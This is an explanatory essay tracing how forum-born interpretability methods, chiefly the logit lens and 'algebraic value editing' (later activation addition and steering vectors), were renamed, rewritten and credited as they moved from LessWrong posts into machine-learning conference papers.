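# How interpretability methods from AI alignment forums were renamed, rewritten and credited in machine learning papers

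## Why were interpretability methods published on forums before conferences?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network. Much of the current work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers in one branch, mechanistic interpretability, try to reverse engineer a network's internal workings. Several methods from this branch first appeared as posts on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites with many readers who worry about the risks of advanced AI. Some of these methods later appeared in machine learning papers, a few under new names. The "logit lens", a method named on the forums in 2020 for reading off a model's provisional guess partway through its computation, kept its name. "Algebraic value editing", a forum name from early 2023 for steering a network by adding vectors to its internal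 state, became "activation addition".

### From tokens to a prediction

Both methods work on the same part of a transformer, a kind of neural network. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a good model should give "all" a high probability after "So long and thanks for".

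The first step is embedding. The model looks up each token's vector, a list of *d* numbers (512 in the original 2017 transformer), in a table. It also encodes the token's position. At this stage the vector for "for" holds information about that word and its position, but nothing about "thanks".

A stack of layers then works on the vector. Jurafsky and Martin give 12 to 96 as a typical number, with some models going higher. Each layer has two parts. Attention takes a weighted sum of information from the current position and earlier ones, which is how "thanks" comes to affect the vector at "for". A feedforward network then processes each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an output of the same length *d*, and the model adds that output to what was already there:

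*r* = *h* + Attention(*h*, earlier positions)

*h*′ = *r* + Feedforward(*r*)

The formulas leave out layer norm, a rescaling step before each part. The running total at a position is called its residual stream. In their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin credit that term to a 2021 report by Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They think this picture is clearer than older descriptions, which used the term "residual connections". The report was published on the web and not in a journal, so at least one textbook term came from informal publishing.

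After the last layer comes unembedding. The model multiplies the final vector by a matrix *U* and gets one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary: logits = *hU*. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*(token *k*) = exp(logit *k*) / sum of exp(logit *j*) over all tokens *j*

The exponential makes every number positive and the division makes them add up to one. If one token's logit exceeds another's by 1, the first token is about 2.7 times as likely. The model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and starts again.

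All the layers read from and write to one stream of fixed width, so an outsider can read or change its contents quite easily. The logit lens multiplies a middle layer's vector by *U* to get a ranking of the tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. Steering adds a chosen vector to the stream and lets the remaining layers run as usual, which may change what the model writes. Neither method requires training a new model, and anyone who can download a small model's weights can try both at home, which helps explain how people without a laboratory could do this work.

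### The forums and the academic route

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about reasoning well. The blog covered AI from early on, since Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI safety. According to LessWrong's FAQ, creating an account requires a username, an email address and a password, so people can post under pseudonyms. One pseudonymous author, nostalgebraist (2020), introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT*. Readers vote posts and comments up or down. The votes an author receives add up to their "karma", and votes from users with more karma count for more. Moderators look over new posts and can reject those from new users. Authors with enough karma (2,000 for a front-page post) can also moderate the comments on their own posts and even delete them, which they couldn't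 do with a referee's review.

The LessWrong team launched the Alignment Forum in 2018 for a narrower group. In the forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* of August 2021, the team counted 50 to 100 members who could post without review. Everything they post also appears on LessWrong. A non-member's submission appears on LessWrong immediately, where the author can keep editing it, and reviewers decide within three days whether to accept it to the Alignment Forum as well. The team said it preferred this to journals, listing immediate publication, easy linking and "distributed rating of quality", which it called "peer review", in quotation marks.

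Anyone could read the Alignment Forum, but membership could be hard to get. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a doctoral student working on interpretability describes applying twice in 2020 and getting no reply. The student finally got a response because a co-author was already a member and knew a moderator. So a person with ordinary academic credentials could find the forum harder to enter than a conference, where every submission at least receives a decision.

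Academic authors usually post a paper on the preprint server arXiv, where moderators check that it looks like research but do not referee it. First-time submitters may need an endorsement from someone who has published there. The authors also submit the paper to a peer-reviewed conference, workshop or journal, where referees recommend acceptance or rejection some months later. Forum comments come faster and in public, from any reader who chooses to comment, whereas referees are assigned to the paper and the author has to answer them.

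Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched the bibliographic database Web of Science for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning". They found isolated works between 2010 and 2022, and 23 publications in 2024. They warn that such searches miss blog and forum work entirely, along with papers on similar research that use another label. The counts therefore understate how much research people were doing, but they give a fair idea of how little of it an academic would have come across under that name.

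### Why so much work stopped at the forum

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024), until mid-2023 most mechanistic interpretability research circulated on blogs and forums, on the chat services Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops, and it rarely reached arXiv or a publication venue. They argue more broadly that two communities were studying language models in parallel, and that the academic one had started first.

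They attribute this partly to the newcomers' backgrounds and motives. Many had no background in language processing, or even in machine learning, and came because they thought language models might pose an existential risk. Since 2021 a training programme called MATS has brought in more people by that route. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) found that the most accessible introductions were still scattered across blogs and lists. People who had learned the subject from blog posts would naturally publish their own work as blog posts.

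*Publish or Perish* (2023), a forum post by the machine learning academic David Krueger, recounts some of the researchers' reasons from conversations the year before. Krueger had been telling safety researchers outside academia to write for machine learning venues. They answered that it was a lot of work, that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, and that they did not know how to write such papers. When Krueger suggested learning or hiring help, they said nobody had the time. Krueger calls the account stylised and was arguing the other side, but several people who replied to the post made the same points themselves. One, who had moved from neuroscience to LessWrong, called waiting for peer review "an insane slowdown on the exchange of ideas".

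Another worry, specific to this field, was that publishing would help the wrong people, since somebody who understands why a network works may be able to build a stronger one. If AI capabilities then grow faster than the means of controlling them, a safety paper has done harm. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) proposed showing work with high potential to advance capabilities to a few trusted people first and sharing the rest widely. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite this post as an example of advocacy against publication, which is a bit harsh. Hobbhahn and Chan also listed benefits of publishing, such as better feedback and more legitimacy, and supported it as long as the work did not advance capabilities more than safety.

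The people replying to Hobbhahn and Chan disagreed about whether progress in alignment can be separated from progress in capabilities. One commenter wrote that "it's all one tech tree", arguing that anyone who understands a network well enough to align it can also improve it, and that interpretability had been harmless so far only because it was not yet any good. Another answered that so few people worked on interpretability, and so many on capabilities, that publishing was bound to help the smaller group more. An academic at the University of Melbourne said that university researchers will publish something in any case, and that interpretability would be the better choice. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Nate Soares of MIRI praised the research but wanted people to keep acknowledging that open publication has drawbacks.

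The worry that publishing would speed up AI capabilities probably kept less work out of conferences than the attention it got would suggest. Engineers at AI companies can read LessWrong for free, so a researcher who feared leaks had reason to avoid the forum too and send a private document to friends. The worry can explain why someone might settle for a forum's smaller and more sympathetic readership, but not why they would post in public at all. Hobbhahn and Chan also posted only in April 2023, when the forum period was nearly over by Saphra and Wiegreffe's dating. In Krueger's account of the earlier conversations, the researchers talk about the time and effort of publishing, and none objects that it would speed up capabilities.

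### The case for arXiv and the conferences

Krueger mainly argued that researchers who talk only to colleagues never hear from outsiders with the expertise they lack, and that machine learning academics were becoming more interested in safety at the time. Krueger suggested that funders make their money conditional on output that outsiders could read. A more cynical argument was that leaving work unpublished protects its author's position, because newcomers must come to the author and stronger competitors stay away. Commenters were unconvinced by this last point. One noted that anyone can follow a link to a forum post, whereas many journals charge for access. Another thought the reason was more mundane, and that either publishing really took too much work or people exaggerated the work because formatting papers is boring.

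The more damaging criticism concerned quality. A commenter who wrote for both audiences said that some forum work would be "quickly demolished as duplicative of work you're unaware of" if it went to peer review. Another had shown forum articles to people in machine learning, who said they had never heard of the author, or that they could not tell whether the claims were even wrong without more code and mathematics. The forum also had defenders. One researcher interested in neuroscience was confident that posts and direct contact had reached far more neuroscientists than papers would have, and reported sometimes being the first person outside the authors' circle and the referees to read a published paper closely.

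ArXiv looked like a compromise between forums and conferences, and forum users had been urging one another to use it since at least August 2022. A preprint appears in Google Scholar, collects citations and puts a date on the author's claim to the idea. Other researchers can cite it without having to explain LessWrong to a referee. Some users thought that submitting a post that already looked like a paper might take less than an hour, but other posts needed much more work. One author estimated that writing a post had taken under 20 hours, excluding the thinking behind it, and then logged 89 hours turning it into an arXiv paper. Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher, submitted a well-regarded forum analysis of "grokking", in which a network that has memorised its training data abruptly learns the general rule. ArXiv's moderators rejected it twice, first as a plain PDF and then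 after proper typesetting.

A co-author recalled that many of those 89 hours went into extra text, figures and citations. An author doing this work for readers who may never have seen the forum also has ample opportunity to reconsider the idea's name.

### What can become of a forum name

A method's own authors sometimes rename it, as they did with algebraic value editing. Other names survive even without a paper from the original author, as with the logit lens, which Nostalgebraist published only as a post. Other researchers used the name in their papers, and Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the logit lens as widely used.

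A rival name can also replace the first one. The researchers who developed activation addition proposed "activation engineering" for all methods that steer a model through its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. In October 2023 Zou and colleagues introduced "representation engineering" for a similar family of methods. The review by Bereska and Gavves uses Zou's term when it discusses manipulating a model's representations. One review isn't enough to show which name became standard, but a name can be replaced this way even if the researchers who coined it keep using it.

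Some methods are never submitted to a conference or journal, so their names appear only on the forum. A search that starts from published papers and works backwards will not find these methods, so any estimate of how often forum names change in publication leaves them out.

A change of name is little evidence of what happened to a method's claims or credit. A paper can drop the forum name and still cite the post on its first page. It can also keep the name but cite only a later paper that made the method respectable, which denies the forum author credit. Or it can keep the name and cite the post while claiming much less than the post did, or more. Names, claims and credit each need a separate check. Researchers can check names by comparing the titles and wording of dated versions, along with any stated reasons for the change. They can check claims by reading the experiments and conclusions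 side by side, and credit by reading the reference lists of later papers. Because forum authors can edit their posts, the current version may already contain the paper's vocabulary, so comparisons need the earliest surviving version.

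## How did "algebraic value editing" become "activation addition" and "steering vectors"?

The name "algebraic value editing" came out of work on a neural network that plays a maze game. In early 2023 Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts on LessWrong as TurnTrout, was mentoring a small team in the MATS programme. The team chose a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when it moved a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes fetched it and sometimes went towards the top right instead. Turner's team wanted to find out what inside the network determined which of the two it did.

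### The cheese vector

Turner first tried subtraction. The team ran the network on two pictures of the same maze, one with the cheese and one without, and recorded the activations at a layer about halfway through. They called the difference between the recordings the "cheese vector". In their toy version with only two activations, a recording of (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without it gives a cheese vector of (1, 1). The real vector had 32,768 numbers. When the team subtracted it from the activations at every step the mouse took, the mouse mostly stopped going for the cheese.

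The team computed the difference between the "with cheese" and "without cheese" activations only once, with the mouse on its starting square. Subtracting that vector from the "with cheese" activations there just gives the "without cheese" activations, but the team kept subtracting the same vector when the mouse was elsewhere and the activations were different. Over 100 mazes, the median probability that the mouse would turn towards the cheese at the deciding fork fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding random numbers of similar size only made the mouse's movements somewhat incoherent.

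The team posted these results in March 2023, along with an "algebraic value-editing conjecture" that people could "deeply modify a range of alignment-relevant model properties" through equally simple sums, with no retraining. To make a language model nicer, for example, they could record its activations on prompts that lead to nice and not-nice answers, take the difference as a "niceness vector", and add it whenever the model runs. Turner had originally given a 60% chance that such edits would work on language models. He lowered this to 35% in early March, after a few other vectors failed in the maze, and raised it to 65% on 9 March after further results. At the end of the post, the team said that simply subtracting the deception from a model probably wouldn't work, but they didn't rule it out.

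On 31 March 2023 Turner published a second maze post, partly in answer to a sceptic on the team who had argued that, if the conjecture were true, the maze network should yield more than one such vector. Turner decided he would become much more pessimistic if he couldn't find another within a day. He took the difference in the network's activations between an ordinary maze and a copy with an extra corridor up to the top-right corner. When he added this difference to the activations, the mouse headed for the corner. He had given this first attempt a 30% chance of working. The two vectors could also be combined, and their effects were roughly additive. The cheese vector worked on nearly all the sister networks that Langosco's group had trained with different cheese placements.

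Turner then imagined a "donut vector" for people. If you recorded someone's brain activity while they watched television with and without the smell of a donut, then added the difference to their brain activity at work, they would want more donuts. He asked readers to bet on whether the team would find similar vectors in language models, including vectors for "love", "accepting death" and "speaking French".

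### What "value editing" claimed

The word "value" fitted the maze results rather badly. If the cheese vector held the mouse's desire for cheese, adding it should have made the mouse keener on cheese, but it made hardly any difference. Turner had the reverse problem with the top-right vector. Adding it attracted the mouse, but subtracting it had almost no effect, and he wrote that he wished he knew why.

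A cheese vector from one maze also usually failed in another. Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, suggested that the vector affected whether the network detected cheese at one particular spot. Subtracting the vector would then hide the cheese, while adding it would only repeat information already in the network. If Grietzer was right, a vector should work in a different maze if the cheese was in the same place, and the team found that it did. The mouse still didn't always behave as if the cheese were absent, so his suggestion can't fully explain the vector's effect.

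At least one reader had a similar doubt. The team had also lured the mouse to chosen spots by raising a single activation in a part of the network that tracks the cheese, and the reader commented that this part seemed more like a belief about where the cheese is than a desire for it. Turner replied that, for him, changing the agent's belief about the cheese's location is part of changing its motivation to seek cheese. He argued that motivation must ultimately consist of simpler computations, and that finding them will feel strange the first few times.

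Turner was drawing on shard theory, which gave the team its nickname. The theory holds that training gives a network several drives, or "shards", rather than a single goal, and that each shard is stronger in some situations than in others. One shard might pull the mouse to nearby cheese while another pulls it to the top right. If a value is just something that influences decisions in certain contexts, the team had arguably edited one.

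Most readers would take "value editing" to mean much more than this. They would think the team had found out what the network cares about and changed it. "Editing" could mislead them too, since people expect edits to a document to last. The vector only has an effect while someone keeps adding it, and the network's weights never change.

### Adding "wedding" to a prompt

*Activation Engineering*, LessWrong's index page for the topic, lists the team's next big post under 13 May 2023, with the title "Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector". GPT-2-XL is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The team now called their operation "activation addition", and they introduced "activation engineering" for the wider family of methods. Activation addition works as follows:

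1. Choose two prompts that differ in the quality you want more of, such as "Love" and "Hate". Pad the shorter one so that both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt as far as layer *l*, and record the residual stream at every token position.
3. Subtract the "Hate" recording from the "Love" recording. The result is the steering vector.
4. Multiply it by a coefficient *c*, which sets the strength.
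5. Run the model on the user's prompt. Just before layer *l*, add the multiplied vector to the residual stream, beginning at the first position, and let the remaining layers run as usual.

In symbols, with *h* for the residual stream of the user's prompt just before layer *l*, and *h*₊ and *h*₋ for the two recordings:

*h*′ = *h* + *c*(*h*₊ − *h*₋)

The team explained the arithmetic with a "wedding" vector and the prompt "I love dogs". GPT-2-XL keeps 1,600 numbers at each position, but the team pretended it keeps only one. Every text starts with a special marker, so "wedding" takes two positions and "I love dogs" takes four. In the team's example, the recording for "wedding" just before layer 6 is −10 at the marker and 36 at the word. The other numbers below are invented to complete the sum, with a blank space as the opposite prompt and a coefficient of 2.

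| | Start marker | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I love dogs", before steering | −10 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| "wedding" | −10 | 36 | | |
| Blank space | −10 | 6 | | |
| "wedding" minus blank space | 0 | 30 | | |
| "I love dogs", after steering | −10 | 68 | 5 | 2 |

At position 1, the value for "I" goes from 8 to 8 + 2 × 30 = 68. The values for "love" and "dogs" don't change at first. But from layer 6 onwards, attention carries some of what the team added at "I" to those positions, which can change the word after "dogs".

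The start marker has the same value in every row because nothing comes before it and the text after it can't affect it. Subtracting a second prompt cancels this value. If the team had added only the "wedding" recording, with a coefficient of 2, they would also have changed the marker's value from −10 to −30, a change unrelated to weddings.

The team found that pairs of prompts worked better than single ones and damaged the model's abilities less. One commenter doubted this and ran a blind test on themself. They judged the output more loving with "Love" alone 15 times and with "Love" minus "Hate" 12 times, and found each more coherent 13 times. Turner replied that the team's evidence came from early testing and that he had no experiment to cite. Pairing may therefore matter less than its use in the standard method suggests, at least for this example.

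Users of the method have to choose a layer and a coefficient. For "Love" minus "Hate", the team used layer 6 and a coefficient of 5, which changed GPT-2-XL's continuation of "I hate you because" from "you're a coward" to "you're a wonderful person". The team preferred later layers for more conceptual changes. To make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, they subtracted "The Eiffel Tower is in France" from "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" at layer 24. In three steered continuations about where people flock to see the tower, GPT-2-XL named the Vatican, Florence and the French Quarter of New Orleans. The vector clearly had an effect, but it was hardly a precise edit. The team also spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make the model speak French and didn't find one. A commenter later got a smaller GPT-2 to produce text that looked vaguely like French, but that model could hardly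 write French even without steering.

Too large a coefficient breaks the model, but GPT-2-XL kept working with surprisingly large ones. Ulisse Mini, another member of the team, traced this to layer norm. Attention operates on a rescaled copy of the residual stream, so later positions never receive the added vector at its full size. But at the position where the team added it, the vector can be so large that later layers' outputs barely change it.

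In the same post, the team pointed out that ordinary prompting is a kind of activation addition, applied at layer 0 with a coefficient of 1. This is a good argument against the old name. Few people would say that adding a sentence to a prompt edits a model's values, and adding the same sort of vector six layers later doesn't obviously do so either.

### Why Turner dropped the old name

The best-documented complaint about the name "algebraic value editing" came from Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, who admired the work. Kwa commented under the GPT-2-XL post that it was the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment Kwa had seen, and that it had lowered Kwa's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by about 1%. When others asked why, Kwa gave a long list of reasons and then some reservations, including that the name sounded overly pretentious because "We don't even know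 what values are!" Kwa didn't think that even reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training chatbots on people's ratings, edits a model's values. The only connection Kwa could see was that the vector modifies something that becomes active in certain contexts. Shard theory describes a value in roughly this way, but Kwa thought this far too broad.

Turner agreed, replying, "I phased out 'algebraic value editing' for exactly that reason." He said that only the code repository and some prediction markets still had the old name, and that he would probably rename the repository "activation_additions".

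The discussion had begun by 25 May 2023, when Kwa revised the opening comment, and the paper appeared on 20 August. Turner said he had already dropped the name when Kwa complained about it, and the team's use of "activation addition" in the GPT-2-XL post supports his account. So the name changed on the forum, between the second maze post at the end of March and the middle of May. The team was still working on the paper then, so no referee can have asked for the change.

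However, the team was already thinking about a conference. Under the same post, one reader asked whether they would put the work on arXiv, and another said that a reading group at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had been confused not to find it there. The team replied that an arXiv version was coming and that they were working with Gavin Leech, who became a co-author, to publish the results as a conference paper. Turner may have begun to consider how a referee would react to the name. A referee would probably have objected to "value editing" for the same reason as Kwa, so we can't tell from the timing alone whether the aim was to be accurate or to get the paper accepted.

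Turner's own explanation still seems the likelier one. He gave it in passing to a friendly critic, and he had reasons from the maze work to distrust the word "values". The team also didn't routinely remove its forum language, since its October 2023 preprint of the maze work kept the forum post's title. Turner may already have been moving away from "values" before the GPT-2-XL post. In the first maze post, he gave odds on changing a language model's "values", but the copy of the second post on his website gives the same odds on changing its "decision-making influences". This is weak evidence because the website copies contain later revisions.

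The new name also refers to a different kind of thing. The algebraic value-editing conjecture was a claim that experiments could have shown to be false, whereas activation addition is a procedure. Turner later treated the two as the same thing. In 2024 Anthropic released "Golden Gate Claude", a version of its chatbot that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because the company had amplified one feature inside the model. Turner returned to the first maze post to claim credit for foreseeing the importance of activation engineering, "then called 'AVEC'", short for the conjecture. He had bet early that the technique would work on language models, and it did. But the conjecture was about deep changes to properties that matter for alignment, and Golden Gate Claude doesn't settle whether the technique can make them.

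### One paper, two titles

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) titled their preprint of 20 August 2023 "Activation Addition: Steering Language Models Without Optimization". They presented it as an investigation of activation engineering and shortened the method's name to "ActAdd". Their code is in a repository called "activation_additions", so Turner carried out that renaming too.

The team announced the paper and its more systematic tests on the Alignment Forum, explaining in brackets that the "new name" replaced the more "theory-laden" one. They had been using the new name on the forum since May, so it was new only to people who had last heard of the method from the maze posts. "Theory-laden" is gentler than Kwa's "pretentious" and makes a slightly different criticism. Philosophers call a description theory-laden if nobody can accept it without also accepting some theory. To agree that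 Turner's team had edited a value, a reader needed a theory of what a value inside a network would be, such as shard theory. Even a researcher who thought shard theory was nonsense could agree that the team had added activations, and could use their term when reporting results.

The later version of the paper keeps the idea behind the old name but moves it from the method's name to a sentence in the discussion. There the authors "speculate" that ActAdd changes the mixture of goals and priorities active in the model.

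In October 2024 the authors changed the title to "Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering". This replaced the name of the specific method with a term they had coined for the whole family of methods, and dropped the words "Without Optimization". The new abstract begins with prompt engineering and finetuning, the usual ways of getting a model to behave as one wants, and presents activation engineering as a way to draw out abilities that these don't reach. The new title makes the parallel with "prompt engineering" easy to see.

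Competition may have played some part in the new title. The rival umbrella term "representation engineering" had been around for a year, and a title is a good place to promote one's own term. Conference review is also a more plausible influence here than it was in 2023, because the acknowledgements in the retitled version include an anonymous referee for ICML, a large machine learning conference. But a referee's influence on the title is only a guess, and "value editing" had been dropped well over a year earlier.

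### "Steering vector" was an academic term

Nishant Subramani, Nivedita Suresh and Matthew Peters had used the phrase "steering vectors" in the title of a 2022 paper on language models, a year before the cheese vector. They chose a target sentence, then searched for a vector that would make the model write it when added to the model's internal state, without changing the weights. They searched by gradient descent, the same process of small corrections that trains neural networks. With these vectors, the model could reproduce English sentences from various sources almost perfectly. They could also turn negative reviews into positive ones, or the reverse, by adding a difference between vectors.

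Turner's team knew this work and listed it in their first maze post as another example of simple vector arithmetic with complex effects on behaviour. In the GPT-2-XL post they wrote that they "call" the added values steering vectors, which could make a hasty reader think they had coined the phrase. They acknowledged that others had steered language models with activation vectors before, and claimed only to be the first to do it without optimisation, which others have disputed. In the abstract of the retitled paper, they cited Subramani and colleagues directly after the words "steering vector".

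The meaning of "steering vector" had shifted by then. Subramani and colleagues had to search for each vector, which encoded a whole sentence. In activation addition, the vector is the difference between two recorded activations. It takes moments to compute and is supposed to capture a quality such as love or an interest in weddings. Researchers now use "steering vector" for both kinds, and for vectors they obtain in other ways.

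This flexibility probably explains why the term "steering vector" became so widely used. "Activation addition" describes a specific method, and people who changed the method had to qualify the name. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) averaged the differences over many pairs of examples, whereas ActAdd uses a single pair, so they added the word "contrastive". A researcher who trains a small classifier on the activations and uses the direction it finds has departed even further from the original method, but can still call the result a steering vector.

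Turner co-wrote the paper with Rimsky and colleagues, and it appeared at the 2024 meeting of ACL, the main academic conference for language processing. The name "activation addition" went from a forum post to the title of a peer-reviewed paper within about 15 months. Coming from LessWrong did not keep the name out of the conference, so the problem with "value editing" was probably something else.

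### The rival names

Kenneth Li and colleagues published "inference-time intervention" in June 2023, while Turner's team was turning its post into a paper. They looked for attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, whose outputs differed most clearly between true and false statements. They then shifted those outputs in the "true" direction while the model wrote its answer. Turner's team noted on the forum that this had doubled performance on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. "Inference time" means the period when a model is running, as opposed to training. The name could literally cover activation addition and most other steering methods, but people mostly use it for Li's method.

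In October 2023, Zou and colleagues used the term "representation engineering" for both reading and changing a model's internal state. A blog post about their paper, vgel.me's *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, called the vector a "control vector", which one can read from the activations or add to them. The post mentioned the GPT-2-XL work by Turner's team only in brackets, as "some similar work" from May 2023. A reader who came to the subject through that post could easily have missed that Turner's team had proposed a different name for the field five months before Zou's paper.

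"Activation steering" has no obvious originator. *Activation Engineering* lists a forum post by Nina Panickssery, dated 9 August 2023, that has the phrase in its title and is about making a chatbot more or less sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they want to hear). Panickssery, under the name Nina Rimsky, also led the "Contrastive Activation Addition" paper. The same researcher therefore used "activation steering" on the forum and "activation addition" at ACL, and the forum post was listed under a third name, "activation engineering". By December 2023, "activation steering" was appearing in arXiv abstracts without explanation.

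| Name | What people use it for | What they take for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Algebraic value editing | Adding and subtracting activation vectors | The network has values, and the vectors change them |
| Activation addition | Adding a vector computed from contrasting prompts | Only that someone adds activations |
| Activation engineering | Any steering of a model through its activations | Changing activations can control behaviour |
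| Steering vector | The vector itself, however someone obtained it | Adding it pushes the output in a chosen direction |
| Activation steering | The practice of adding such vectors | The same |
| Inference-time intervention | Mostly Li's method of shifting chosen attention heads | The change happens while the model runs |
| Representation engineering | Reading concepts from activations, and changing them | The vectors correspond to concepts |

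"Representation engineering" is the most theory-laden of the surviving names. Suppose a researcher computes a vector from honest and dishonest answers, and the honest ones are also shorter and more formal. The vector may capture tone rather than honesty. Adding it would change the activations, but might not change the model's representation of honesty. Kwa's objection to "values" would apply here less strongly, since researchers have a better idea of what it means for a network to represent something than to value it.

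### Which names people use now

Researchers have not settled on a single name. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) uses Zou's term as the name of an "emerging discipline" for detecting and editing concepts such as honesty, harmfulness and power-seeking. It also lists "activation steering" as a keyword, which may help people who know the methods by that name find it. Some researchers combine the terms as "representation-based steering".

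By late 2024, "activation steering" had entered university teaching. In *Steering*, a page for a course on the insides of neural networks, Loftus, Gandikota and Troitskii (2024) describe it as a technique that had developed rapidly over the previous year. They begin its history with a paper on how models that write computer code mispredict types, the labels for kinds of data in a program. A student who started there would learn the method under a name that Turner's team had not chosen, and through a paper on a very different subject from the team's experiments with mazes and weddings.

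The forum has also moved toward the newer names. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* is a forum post that extends the original maze research to an agent with several targets. It has an illustration made with Nano Banana Pro, which Google released in November 2025, so it can't be much older than that. The post credits the maze research with leading Turner and colleagues to discover that "activation steering" is effective in language models.

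## What did authors change to turn a forum post into a conference paper?

Turner's team had dropped the term "value editing" before any referee saw the work. Over the next year and a half, they rewrote the GPT-2-XL post for at least two conferences, ICML and ICLR. They cut most of the speculation and added benchmarks. At first they claimed more than they had on the forum, and later considerably less.

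### What the conferences ask for

The large machine learning and language-processing conferences use double-blind review, in which referees don't know who wrote a paper and authors don't know who refereed it. Authors therefore have to discuss their own earlier work, including forum posts, in the third person, and can't write "as we showed on LessWrong". ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR let authors put a signed version online during review, so posting an idea on a forum first doesn't disqualify the paper, although it weakens the blinding. The GPT-2-XL post, for example, has a karma score of more than 400, and a referee interested in steering could easily have read it.

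From 2018, ACL barred authors from posting, updating or publicising a preprint with their names on it between one month before the submission deadline and the decision. This "anonymity period" made things difficult for researchers who publish by posting online. ACL abolished it in January 2024, and a paper by forum researchers won an award at its conference that August. The rule change doesn't explain the award, because Rimsky and colleagues had put their preprint online in December 2023, two months before the deadline, which the old rule also allowed.

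Conferences also tell referees which earlier work an author ought to know. In its guide for 2025, ICLR excused authors for missing work that had not appeared in a peer-reviewed conference or journal, including papers available only on arXiv. Authors also don't have to compare their results with work that came out shortly before the deadline, which ACL defines as within three months. Under these rules, academics could overlook LessWrong posts, including the one on GPT-2-XL, so Turner's team had good reason to want a version that other researchers were expected to know.

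Referees expect more than the written rules require. They look for a related-work section, tests on datasets that other people have used, and baselines, meaning the results of rival methods and of the unaltered model on the same tests. ICLR tells referees that falling short of the state of the art (the best result so far) is not in itself a reason to reject a paper, and ACL warns its referees against rejecting papers for that reason alone. Better results probably still help a paper get accepted, as many authors suspect.

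None of these rules covers the names of methods. Blind review could give authors an indirect reason to rename one, since a referee who recognises a distinctive name from LessWrong will know whose paper it is. But a new name would hide their identity only if they kept it out of public view. Turner's team used "activation addition" publicly from the start, so anyone who searched for it would have found them.

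### Who did the rewriting

David Udell wrote and edited much of the GPT-2-XL post, and Turner wrote much of the rest. They brought in Gavin Leech for the paper. When the team announced the preprint in August 2023, they credited Udell with the post that "formed the basis for the paper" and listed Leech as technical writer. By October 2024 they were also crediting Leech with the main text, the literature review, the figures, the formal version of the algorithm and the design of new experiments. Juan Vazquez, who joined later, ran the toxicity and sentiment experiments.

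Leech's website lists 190 hours of Leech's own work on the paper by Turner and colleagues, which had seven authors. Another forum author logged 89 hours for turning a post into a preprint. These figures largely support the researchers who told Krueger that they had no time to write papers.

### More systematic tests

The GPT-2-XL post relied heavily on examples. For most of them, the team generated three steered continuations and printed the best one. For the "Love" minus "Hate" example at the top, they chose from thirty because they wanted a striking change of tone without swearing. They disclosed how they chose the examples, but readers can't judge how often steering works from one hand-picked continuation.

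The post did contain some measurements. To find out whether a vector damages the model, the team used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−average of log *p*(token) over the text)

The team had GPT-4 write summaries of trends in the wedding and shipping industries, then measured GPT-2-XL's perplexity on each sentence with and without a "weddings" vector at layer 16. A model with a perplexity of 20 is about as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The vector multiplied perplexity by 0.875 on the wedding sentences and by 0.994 on the others. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence instead multiplied it by 0.890 and 1.132, so the word helped almost as much with weddings but made the model noticeably worse at predicting other text. The team admitted that this was a weak test of steering against prompting, because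 no sensible person would write a prompt that way. They had only wanted to check that the vector does something different from inserting an extra word.

For the August 2023 preprint, they replaced GPT-4's essays with OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. They sampled 300,000 documents, half of which contained at least one wedding-related word, and again found that the vector lowered perplexity where weddings were relevant and left it about the same elsewhere. This was better evidence because the text came from people who had never heard of the experiment, and other researchers can repeat the test.

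The paper also added an experiment that tested the "weddings" vector at each of GPT-2-XL's 48 layers. The team gave the model the prompt "I went up to my friend and said" and generated 200 continuations per setting. They counted a continuation as a success if it contained any of nine words, such as "bride" or "honeymoon". More than 90% succeeded with the vector added at layer 6, compared with about 2% without it. Adding the vector at the first layer already had an effect, and the effect declined after layer 6.

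The post gave readers a reason to be careful with that figure, because the team had picked the prompt to give GPT-2-XL an opportunity to bring up weddings. In the later ICLR version, Turner and colleagues tried a range of topics, generated 1,000 continuations for each, and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether they were on topic. Steering increased relevance on every topic, but only by 5 to 25%, which is less than someone who had read only "more than 90%" would expect.

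The team also checked whether steering made the model forget facts. They used 29,774 sentences based on ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, each with a word for the model to fill in. They measured how often the right word was among the model's *K* most likely predictions, for several values of *K*. The wedding vector made almost no difference. This is reassuring about that vector, but the test was easy. Weddings have little to do with most everyday facts, and predicting a single word doesn't test whether the model stays coherent over a whole paragraph.

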